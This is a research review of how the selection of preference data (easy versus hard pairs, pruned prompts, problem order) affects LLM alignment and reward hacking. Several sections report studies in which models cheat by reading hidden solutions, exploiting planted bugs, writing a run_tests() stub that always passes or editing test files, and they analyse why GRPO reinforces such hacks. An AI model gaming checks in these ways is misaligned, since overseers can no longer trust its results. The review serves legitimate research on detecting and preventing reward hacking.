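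In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the value of each pair directly. Their measure, influence, is the dot product of the gradient of the pair's loss and the gradient of the average loss on a validation set. A positive value means a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third.

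Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse at ranking new pairs. With the highest third, the average margin on new pairs kept growing, but the loss on them fell and then rose, because the models were enlarging a few margins that were already big while shrinking many others. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily.

Computing influence takes hours even for a small model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that are faster to compute. One is the implicit margin. The other is how much lower a pair's loss is under a model trained on the validation set. They kept only pairs in the middle range on both scores, which removed pairs with very high or very low implicit margins. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 64% of the pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 87.1% against its own starting point on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 78.4% when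 trained on all the pairs. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 71.5% and 63.9%. This is the best result for any method that deletes some of the easiest pairs, although removing the hardest pairs at the same time may have produced most of the gain.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, by Huang and colleagues, combines two measures in another way, favouring pairs with a large outside margin and a small implicit one. These pairs have a clear difference in quality that the policy has not learned yet. When Zhang and colleagues tried this rule in their own setting, it reached 80.9% with Llama and 71.1% with Qwen. The rule also comes closer than a simple loss cut-off to what the proposal needs, because it can drop pairs the policy has already learned without dropping others just because their difference in quality is clear.

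### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "hard", which covers near-ties, difficult questions and wrong labels. The mix depends on how a study measures difficulty. Selecting pairs with a small margin under an ideal scorer yields only pairs whose answers are close in quality, while selecting pairs with a high loss also picks up those in which the annotator chose the worse answer. The meaning of "easy" also depends on the measure. A large margin from an independent reward model is better evidence of a difference in quality than a large margin from a policy trained on the same labels.

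Wrong labels are common enough to matter. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a reward model from UltraFeedback's creators was only 66% to 71% accurate, and that an independent reward model disagreed with the labels in many open datasets. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 512 human-labelled pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times for fewer than 40%. Among the fifth with the largest margins, it did so for more than half, and it agreed with the human label 83% of the time.

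Gao and colleagues doubt that label errors explain why hard pairs do harm. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, the policy did not improve. But reversing labels helps only if most of them are wrong. If 30% of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong.

Better evidence for their view comes from a narrower task, detecting sexist text. *RA-DPO* (2026) reports that training on the 554 most uncertain pairs among those where all annotators agreed scored 6.5 percentage points below training on an ordinary random draw. A random draw from the unanimous pairs also scored 3.0 points lower, so restricting the data to unanimous pairs explains some of the drop. Replacing each label in the ordinary draw with one annotator's vote changed 17% of the labels but lowered the score by at most 1.7 points. Hard pairs can evidently make poor training data even when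 their labels are reliable.

Hard pairs seem to harm larger models less. On the 7,000-pair dataset, Gao and colleagues estimated that the best share to keep, starting from the easiest, was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. In *Less is More*, training on the tenth of pairs with the largest combined margins raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen 2.5 by 6.5 points at 7 billion parameters but only 0.2 points at 14 billion. If this trend continues, the advantage of easy pairs may be small for the much larger models that leading developers train.

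The value of a pair may depend on the model in other ways. Zhang and colleagues found that their method chose more similar pairs for models from the same family than for models from different families. But when Qi and colleagues used three different models to choose a tenth of Skywork, the resulting reward models differed in accuracy by only about 1 point.

The share of pairs kept also matters. Lin and colleagues got the best results with 40% to 60% of the pairs, and suggest that keeping too few teaches the reward model a "relatively simplified preference". Qi and colleagues compared their method with what they call Selective DPO, but they kept only 10% of the pairs instead of 50%. They also describe it as a method based on policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, which does not match the published description. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about which approach is better.

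The best way to choose a small subset of pairs and the best way to trim a large dataset can differ. If a developer can use only 5,000 pairs, easy ones may be the safest choice because their labels are mostly right. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that 5,000 pairs with large score gaps gave higher win rates than 5,000 with small gaps. But the same paper argues for keeping the small-gap pairs in the full training set and changing how the policy learns from them.

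### What AI-judged win rates can hide

If the judge has the same biases as the training data, learning a shortcut will raise a policy's win rate and look like an improvement. This is a particular risk with UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores behind the labels and a later version of GPT-4 often judges the policies. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, rewarding length alone raised win rates about as much as the real reward models did.

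Length-controlled win rates remove part of this problem. The table below gives the gain in percentage points over training on all the pairs, calculated from the AlpacaEval 2 results of Gao and colleagues, *Less is More* and Qi and colleagues, in that order:

| Pairs kept | Model and data | Gain in win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50%, held-out loss | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 16.4 | 12.0 |
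| Easiest 50%, held-out loss | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Easiest 10%, combined margins | Llama 3 8B Base, UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Easiest 10%, combined margins | Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Easiest 10%, combined margins | Llama 3 8B Base, answers by Llama | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Easiest 10%, combined margins | Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers by Llama | 4.0 | 4.1 |
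| Hardest 10%, implicit margin | Llama 3.1 8B, SHP | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hardest 10%, implicit margin | Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Hardest 10%, implicit margin | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Hardest 10%, implicit margin | Llama 3.1 8B, RLHFlow | 1.5 | 1.1 |

In eight of the ten cases, the ordinary win rate rose more than the length-controlled one, which suggests that part of the gain came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour long answers. The gain from easy pairs is still substantial after length control, but this does not adjust for formatting, a confident tone or flattery.

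Selecting pairs does not seem to slow the growth in answer length either. *Less is More* also tested three rounds of DPO on fresh answers from a Llama 3 8B Instruct policy, keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs in each round. The length-controlled win rate in the last round was 48.5% with selection and 44.5% without, but answers became about a third longer between the first round and the third in both cases.

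Tests on new prompts provide only limited evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and found gains on three sets of prompts from outside that dataset, including Arena-Hard, where Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 81.4% to 88.4%. The improvement was therefore not specific to the training prompts, but language models judged those answers too. Lin and colleagues tested their policies on held-out prompts from the same dataset they trained on and did not control for length. Gao and colleagues chose to keep 50% of the pairs after seeing results on the same AlpacaEval prompts they later used for the final comparison.

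Selective DPO had much higher win rates than ordinary DPO, but for three of the four models its average score was lower on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with fixed answers. Mistral 7B did worst on school maths problems, where its score fell from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the deleted pairs included much of the maths, and because the policy often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

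Lin and colleagues also tested directly for shortcuts by checking whether their Llama 2 reward models favoured answers that were sycophantic or showed other signs of risky behaviour. If large-margin pairs mainly taught shortcuts, reward models trained on them should have favoured such answers more than the baseline models did. Overall they favoured them slightly less, but the results varied so much with the share of pairs kept that the difference may be noise.

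## Training runs that measure reward hacking as data difficulty changes

The proposal's fourth premise is that a policy hacks its reward less if the reward model was trained without the easy pairs. No known study has tested this directly by deleting low-loss pairs from a reward model's training data and then plotting gold reward against the amount of optimisation. Pair-selection studies such as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* report benchmark scores, from which we can't tell whether the training reward and true quality diverged during training.

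The set-up that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in 2022 could test whether removing easy pairs reduces reward hacking, with only small changes. A researcher could train one reward model on all the pairs, another without the easiest half and a third without a random half, then optimise a policy against each and compare the gold-reward curves. In the original experiments the gold reward model labelled the training pairs, so the gold reward shared any bias in the labels. To test whether deletion removes a length bias, the researcher would need labels from a source with a length bias that the gold reward lacks. The researcher should also compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the initial policy, since deletion can weaken the whole reward. Small policies might be enough, since the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar for larger ones in the 2022 experiments.

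In existing experiments, researchers have dropped easy pairs while training a policy directly on preferences, dropped easy prompts from reinforcement learning, or made tasks harder and counted how often models cheated.

### Dropping easy pairs while the policy trains

The rule closest to the proposal's comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*. Like DPO, their method trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but it stops learning from a pair once the pair has become easy for the policy. It defines the implicit reward margin as

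M = (log-probability of the chosen answer / its length) − (log-probability of the rejected answer / its length)

with length counted in tokens. Dividing by length means that an answer's value does not depend simply on how many tokens it has. The loss for each pair is

max(0, γ − M)

where γ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. Below the cut-off, the slope of the loss is constant, so every pair pulls equally hard on its margin. Above it, the loss and its gradient are both zero.

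Suppose γ is 0.4, the margin at which tokens in the chosen answer are, on average, about 1.5 times as likely as those in the rejected one. A pair with a margin of 0.5 then has no influence on training, while pairs with margins of 0.3 and −2 both have full influence, even though at −2 the policy strongly prefers the rejected answer. The method therefore keeps learning from wrongly labelled pairs as long as the policy disagrees with their labels.

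SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the same length-adjusted margin as RePO, but with the usual logistic loss, which lowers a pair's weight gradually as the margin grows. At the settings Wu and colleagues used for one of their models, a pair with a margin of 0.3 has a weight of 0.73 and a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a weight of 0.27. They prove that these weights approach RePO's all-or-nothing rule as SimPO's loss multiplies the margin by a larger factor.

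In a 467-step run with the cut-off γ set to 0.4, the share of pairs with margins above the cut-off rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. These pairs stayed in the dataset, and a pair could regain its influence if later updates pushed its margin back below 0.4.

Wu and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with γ set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At γ = 0, a pair drops out of training as soon as the policy ranks its two answers correctly, so most pairs soon drop out. At γ = 1, few do. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, rose and then fell as γ increased. The researchers interpret the decline at high γ as reward hacking. They fitted it with the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reinforcement learning, but replaced the distance from the starting model with the average margin, and gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4.

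The experiment relies on an AI judge with its own biases, and it changes two things at once. A lower γ drops easy pairs sooner, but it also limits how far the policy pushes any margin, which probably keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The second effect resembles early stopping and could produce the same hump even if the easy pairs contained no shortcuts. Separating the two effects would require a run that dropped random pairs at the same rate, or one that excluded the easy pairs from the start and let the other margins grow freely.

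Nor is the run with γ = 1 equivalent to ordinary training on all the data, because RePO keeps pulling at full strength until a pair's margin reaches 1. A fairer comparison adds the cut-off to an existing method without changing how that method computes the margin. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw | Gemma 2 9B, length-controlled | Gemma 2 9B, raw |
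|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 70.4 | 66.9 |
| DPO with the cut-off | 50.3 | 51.8 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| SimPO | 55.6 | 49.6 | 72.4 | 65.0 |
| RePO (SimPO's margin with the cut-off) | 57.7 | 51.1 | 73.6 | 66.6 |

The cut-off helped in every column, by 1.2 to 4.3 points. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a raw win rate in this range is about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the smaller gains. With DPO, the raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled one on both models, which suggests longer answers contributed to the improvement.

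Another RePO experiment suggests that easy pairs are useful early in training. Gradually lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during a run improved performance, while keeping it high throughout (1.0 to 0.8) or low throughout (0 to 0.2) did worse. The successful schedule let the policy learn from nearly all the pairs first and dropped the easy ones later. The proposal deletes easy pairs before training begins, on the theory that the model picks up the shortcuts in the early steps. RePO cannot prevent that early learning, because it drops a pair only after the pair has become easy.

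### Keeping only the lowest-scoring prompts

A team at ByteDance found evidence that easy data encourage reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a method called Pre-PPO. The team added five million new prompts, mostly on mathematics, coding, instruction-following and creative writing, to an initial set of one million. The extra prompts did not improve the policy. Its test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined, as it learned to produce patterns of wording that raised the reward without improving the answers.

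To find out why, the team looked at the rewards on the new prompts. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For other tasks, a second reward model picked the best of several answers from the model that had gone through only the first stage of training. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean the policy was beating strong references almost everywhere. When the team read the high-scoring answers, they found many were worse than the references and exploited the reward model, especially at the highest scores.

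Pre-PPO adjusts for differences in typical scores between subjects, then keeps only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. The team added these roughly 500,000 prompts to the original million and trained again. In a model with about 150 billion parameters, the overall score on their harder test set rose from 34.0 to 35.1. Putting coding and mathematics prompts first as well raised it to 35.4. Human evaluators also preferred the model with both changes, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4, but they did not assess Pre-PPO separately.

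In a model with about 25 billion parameters, Pre-PPO and ordinary training on the original prompts performed about equally well for the first 2,000 steps. Ordinary training then levelled off, while Pre-PPO kept improving until step 4,000. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results noticeably worse.

The later plateau could mean that the selected prompts are harder to hack, as the team concludes, or that half a million new prompts gave the policy more to learn, whatever their scores. The comparison runs used none of the new prompts, so they do not show how well a random 10% would have done. The results for 20% and 50% are partial evidence that selection matters, because adding more prompts with higher scores did harm. The team identified hacking by reading answers and noting when test scores stalled, and did not count how often it occurred under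 each method. Pre-PPO also removes prompts, not preference pairs, so it does not change any shortcuts in the reward model.

Further analysis suggests that easy prompts were harmful only in some subjects. When the team restored the mathematics and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had excluded, overall performance still improved slightly. They conclude that the harm came from creative writing and role-play prompts, which had no correct answer to compare with. On those tasks, the reward model could detect large differences between answers but gave similar scores to answers that differed slightly.

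How long test scores kept rising also depended on the source of the reward. On tasks with automatic verifiers, such as programs that run the policy's code, scores rose throughout training. When the reward model had a correct solution to compare with, scores rose until about step 2,800. Without a correct solution, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. A prompt's high score may therefore be a warning sign of reward hacking mainly where the reward is unreliable.

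*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied smaller models and found that the opposite rule worked better. A policy wrote several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then was trained with DPO on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The study measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten answers, with lower averages meaning harder prompts. Dropping the hardest quarter of the prompts slightly improved AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Keeping only the easiest 30% worked best, raising the length-controlled win rate of Tulu, a Llama 3.1 8B model, from 34.4% to 38.9%. Keeping a random 30% gave 33.5%.

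The study did not measure hacking, but the lengths of the answers suggest some occurred. With the easiest 30% of the data, Tulu's raw win rate rose by 9.3 points, about twice the length-controlled gain. Separately, the team compared training on prompts from the hardest quarter with training on an equal number from the rest. The easier prompts produced answers about 40% longer with Tulu and 18% longer with Mistral 7B. With a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two sets gave nearly the same length-controlled win rate, 34.3% and 34.8%, but the easier prompts still produced answers about 8% longer.

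The two results may be compatible. A ByteDance score above 0.5 meant that the policy had supposedly beaten a strong reference, so a very high score was a reason to suspect the reward model. Xiao, Kim and colleagues used the average reward, which mostly reflects how well a model can answer the prompt. The amount of optimisation also differed. Pre-PPO had no advantage until after 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and a single round of DPO may end before much reward hacking develops.

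### More cheating on harder tasks

When a program checks the answers, researchers can plant a loophole and record each time a model uses it, which lets them measure hacking without an AI judge or manual inspection. These experiments have mostly found more hacking on harder tasks, the reverse of the ByteDance pattern.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play three games: the word-guessing game Wordle, the disk puzzle Tower of Hanoi and the sliding-tile 15-Puzzle. The models could also use a simulated file system, where the researchers had hidden the solution and a copy of the game's source code with an exploitable bug. Reading the solution or using the bug counted as a hack.

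Each game had five levels of difficulty. The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the other two games harder by adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. The hack rate fell when the loophole itself was harder to exploit. Each model played only ten games at each level, so the individual rates are imprecise. Opening the solution file may also sometimes have been closer to exploration than cheating.

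*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that use software tools. Its hard tasks take two to ten times as much work to complete honestly as the standard versions but have the same loopholes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the hard ones. The increase was larger for models that already cheated more on the standard tasks.

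Both of these studies tested finished models, so they show when a model uses a loophole but not how it learns to do so during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied training itself, with 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show that function. The model could therefore write its own version that always passed, which earned the same reward as a correct solution. *SimHack* defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

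The order of the problems had a large effect on when hacking began. When the team ordered them from most to least often solved by the starting model, a common way to arrange training data, hacking took over earlier than with many of the alternatives. They suggest that this order concentrated hard problems late in training, when correct answers were rarer and offered "weaker competition" to hacks that the policy had already discovered.

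They also used a simulator, fitted to runs with a smaller model, to choose four hand-designed orders for the training problems. In real training runs, these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The share of correct answers without hacking was also slightly higher before the onset. Every order contained the same problems, so a developer may be able to delay hacking considerably without deleting any.

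These runs changed the order of the problems but not the overall difficulty of the set. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models trained on easier sets of programming problems hacked less often.

### Why cheating spreads where honest success is rare

The competition between honest answers and hacks follows from how the training algorithm assigns credit. The SimHack runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely, is

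(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and a fraction p of the group passes, each passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as passing becomes rarer. If every answer passes or none does, the rewards are all equal, so their standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

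Now suppose that one of 16 answers is a hack that passes, and that some of the others pass honestly:

| Honest passes out of 16 | Advantage of the hack | Hack's share of all positive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.65 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.48 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 15 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces the hack eight times as strongly on a prompt that the policy can never solve as on one that it solves honestly three quarters of the time. On the impossible prompt, the hack is also the only answer that training reinforces. Without the loophole, the policy would have learned nothing from that prompt, because every answer would have failed. On an easy prompt where all 15 other answers are correct, the hack earns no more reward than they do, so training does not reinforce it.

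Deleting easy prompts from such a training run would therefore leave a larger share of each batch in the top rows of the table. The same logic applies to the SimHack runs, although their rewards were slightly more complicated because they included partial credit for code that compiled.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account in a simpler test environment. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and they could edit both the solution file and the file that tested it. The training reward depended on whether the test passed. The researchers separately tracked a true reward for solving the puzzle, but never gave it to the policy.

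Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. One of these typically changed the target to match an expression it could calculate. The researchers then tried training models on about 15,600 sample solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. Several models that had not hacked before now hacked, and one cheated on 96% of puzzles in its final evaluation.

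Some models turned to hacking after their true reward levelled off, as the competition account predicts. But others gave up correct solutions they had already been producing. Frequently solving puzzles honestly therefore only partly protects a model against hacking, at least once it has seen examples of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the puzzles, so their results do not show how much of the hacking was due to difficulty.

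### The cost of avoiding hard prompts

If hacking were the only concern, a developer could simply train on easy prompts. But GRPO learns little from them, as Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, showed with school mathematics problems. They measured difficulty by how often the starting model solved each problem in five attempts, then trained on a tenth of the problems at a time. The first three columns of numbers give the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points. The last two give the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed, so that the policy could learn something:

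| Model | Gain, easiest 10% | Gain, random 10% | Gain, hardest 10% | Useful steps, easiest 10% | Useful steps, hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 3.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 7.8% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 6.6% | 40.2% |

Models gained the most from training on the hardest tenth of the problems, but the gains from a random tenth were only 1 to 5 points smaller. Most models gained little from the easiest tenth because they soon solved those problems every time, and the advantages fell to zero. But Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker at the start, gained 36.5 points from the easiest tenth, compared with 40.3 from the hardest.

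Pikus and colleagues measured accuracy, not hacking. GRPO gives the largest advantage to rare successes, which explains both their result and the competition mechanism. On a hard problem, the rare success may be the policy's first correct solution or its first successful hack. Whether hard prompts are the most valuable or the most dangerous therefore depends on whether the check has loopholes. A mixed set may be a reasonable compromise, since a random tenth of the data gave most of the benefit.

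### Automatic checks and learned rewards

The same reasoning may explain why easy prompts seemed to encourage hacking at ByteDance but not in the programming experiments. An automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward, so an easy prompt soon stops affecting the policy. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so even when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, the policy keeps optimising the remaining differences in score, which come mostly from style or error.

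If an automatic check gives four correct answers to the earlier question about boiling an egg a reward of 1 each, training on them has no effect. Suppose instead that a reward model with a slight preference for longer answers scores them 1.00, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.13. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about −1.0, −0.6, 0 and 1.6, so it reinforces the longest answer more strongly than it would reinforce a correct answer if two of the four were wrong and length did not count. ByteDance used PPO, which does not rescale the scores within each prompt's group in this way, so the effect would be smaller, but training would still favour the longer answer.

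Very hard prompts could cause the same problem under a learned reward. If all four answers gave the wrong time, length would again be the main difference between them. If so, the safest prompts are those where the policy's answers still vary in quality, because the reward can then measure those differences. No experiment described here varied difficulty and reward type together to test this, although restoring ByteDance's mathematics prompts did no harm, which is consistent with it.

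The competition mechanism applies to the prompts used to train a policy with reinforcement learning, not to the preference pairs used to train a reward model. A reward model is not trained to earn rewards, so deleting its easy pairs does not directly give hacks an advantage. If the reward model and the policy use separate data, a developer could delete the reward model's easy pairs and keep the policy's easy prompts. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so deleting an easy pair can also remove its prompt from the policy's training.

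## What is lost when easy pairs are deleted

Deleting an easy pair also removes anything else the reward model would have learned from it. The model learns from the pair about boiling an egg that a wrong number makes an answer worse. A developer who deletes that pair to reduce a length bias loses this lesson without reducing the bias. How much is lost depends on whether the model can learn the same lesson from other pairs, which topics and people the deleted pairs represented, and how many of the remaining labels are wrong.

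### Gaps in the answers the reward model has seen

As the policy trains, it moves towards answers unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model has to score them anyway. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put a limit on how wrong the reward model's weights can be. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the weights that minimise the usual loss on n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

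‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

The terms have these meanings:

- The left side is the distance between the fitted and true weights, measured using the matrix Σ + λI. Σ is the average of Δφ Δφᵀ over the pairs, where Δφ is again the list of feature differences. An error in some direction counts heavily if many pairs differ in that direction, and hardly at all if few do.
- More features (d) or a demand for more certainty (a smaller δ) loosens the limit, and more pairs (n) tighten it.
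- γ is the value of p(1 − p), the factor from the Fisher information, for a pair with a very large margin.
- B is the largest size the weights can have, and λ is a small number that keeps the formula usable when no pair differs in some direction. C is a constant.

Suppose that 9,600 of 10,000 pairs differ only in length and the other 400 differ only in whether the answer is on topic, with every difference equal to 1. When λ is close to zero, the bound on the error in a single weight is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of pairs that differ in that feature. Deleting 300 of the 400 on-topic pairs doubles the bound for the on-topic weight, and deleting 396 makes it ten times as large. If all 400 are deleted, the data no longer bound that error, however many length pairs remain. A reward model could then give a high score to a fluent answer to the wrong question. A loss-based rule would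 probably delete the on-topic pairs early, because annotators almost always choose the on-topic answer.

The formula overstates the loss in one respect, because it applies the same γ to every pair. A pair with a margin of 3 has a p(1 − p) of only 0.045, compared with 0.25 for a near-tie, so a thousand such easy pairs contain about as much information as 180 near-ties with the same feature differences. Deleting the easy pairs loses little information if those near-ties exist. But an off-topic answer rarely comes close to winning, so there may be few hard pairs that could replace the easy ones.

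A poorly estimated weight matters more once a policy optimises the reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many pairs are used to fit the reward. An answer that appears in few comparisons can get a high fitted reward by chance, and the policy will then pick it. They propose judging each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, as long as the data cover the answers that the best policy would give. The data need not cover bad answers, because the method already penalises uncertainty.

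The KL penalty can be seen as a form of caution because it keeps the policy close to its starting model. Deleting pairs with plainly bad answers should therefore do the most harm when the penalty is weak. However, a strong penalty does not make up for missing good answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no explicit gradient that makes high-reward answers more likely if the training pairs contain none. Deleting an easy pair also deletes its chosen answer, which may be one of the best in the dataset.

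*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* shows how much coverage of answers can matter. In each of four training rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200. With fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers, the gold reward stayed positive even beyond that point.

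Older pairs remained useful. Training the reward model on pairs from all rounds gave the best results, partly because there were more of them. But even with the same number of pairs, a mixture of old and new ones did slightly better than the newest pairs alone.

### Adding easy pairs to reduce reward hacking

If reward models lack examples of plainly bad answers, adding some should help. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding pairs whose rejected answer was a response to a different prompt.

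In their causal argument, a label may depend on how well each answer meets the prompt or on features unrelated to it, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. In ordinary preference data both answers are on topic, so a reward model can do well while ignoring the prompt. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time, always choosing the longer answer gives 80% accuracy. If the two causes are perfectly correlated, no amount of such data can separate them. Moving an answer to another prompt separates them, because the answer keeps its length and formatting but is no longer relevant.

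For each prompt, the team took the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts. Each of the prompt's own two answers is labeled better than each of the four taken from elsewhere, which gives eight new pairs. Any two of those four are labeled a tie, which gives six more. A long answer that won for its own prompt now also loses under other prompts, so length predicts the label less well.

The team trained reward models from Gemma 2 9B on about 700,000 ordinary pairs, with and without the additions. They then used each reward model to label pairs for DPO, and to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2:

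| Measure | Ordinary pairs | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench accuracy, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench accuracy, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench accuracy, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| DPO, raw win rate | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| DPO, length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO, average answer length (characters) | 2,416 | 1,723 |
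| Best of 8, length-controlled win rate | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best of 64, length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |

Choosing from 64 answers instead of 8 puts more pressure on the reward model. The extra choice raised the length-controlled win rate by less than 4 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15 points with the other. Most of the benefit came from the pairs whose rejected answer was off-topic, since DPO still reached 51.7% without the ties.

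They also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. When some candidate answers began with this phrase, the ordinary reward model picked those answers more often than the model trained with the added pairs did. This is direct evidence that the added pairs made a known shortcut harder to exploit.

The result is weaker evidence that low-loss pairs are valuable, because the team also removed low-loss pairs from the data they added. Expecting most of the added pairs to be too easy to learn from, they ran the ordinary reward model on a random half and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. For a pair with an off-topic loser, that means a loss of at least 0.22. Roughly a third met this threshold. These pairs look trivial to a person, but the ordinary reward model had not learned them properly.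 The additions also more than tripled the training set, and no comparison run added the same number of ordinary pairs.

The random pairings that Singhal and colleagues added to WebGPT are a closer test, because they were easy for the reward model and still weakened its length bias.

Later work has mostly extended the method. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) alters the features that make an answer good so that the reward model gives them more weight. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes causal methods like RRM as limited to the existing preference data. Its own method automatically searches for answers that the reward model scores wrongly and adds them to the data.

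*Nemotron-Cascade* creates subtler off-topic answers by giving a strong language model a slightly altered prompt, then using the response as the rejected answer to the original prompt. This answer is well written and nearly relevant, so the pair is harder to learn but still trains the reward model to take the prompt into account.

### Topics that deletion thins out

Easy pairs are unlikely to be spread evenly across topics, so a single loss cut-off may remove much more of one topic than another. The clearest measurements come from image classification, where classes take the place of topics. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) compared several pruning methods by their accuracy on the worst class. One method keeps the images whose predictions fluctuate most during training. It arguably performed best on average when a standard network learned CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes,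 but it deleted some classes entirely when it kept only a tenth of the images.

That method tended to sacrifice difficult classes. The methods most like removing easy pairs, which keep the images with the largest errors or gradients, did less damage to the worst class. They tend to delete more from the easy classes, but this rarely made worst-class accuracy higher than training on the full dataset did.

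In a simple example, two equally common classes lie on a line, and one is twice as spread out as the other. The boundary that minimises the average error misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one. Deleting the examples nearest the centre of each class removes more of the compact class but barely moves the boundary, because the examples near the boundary remain. Randomly deleting as many examples from each class as before moves the boundary and reduces errors on the spread-out class. With the best class proportions, both error rates are 9.1%.

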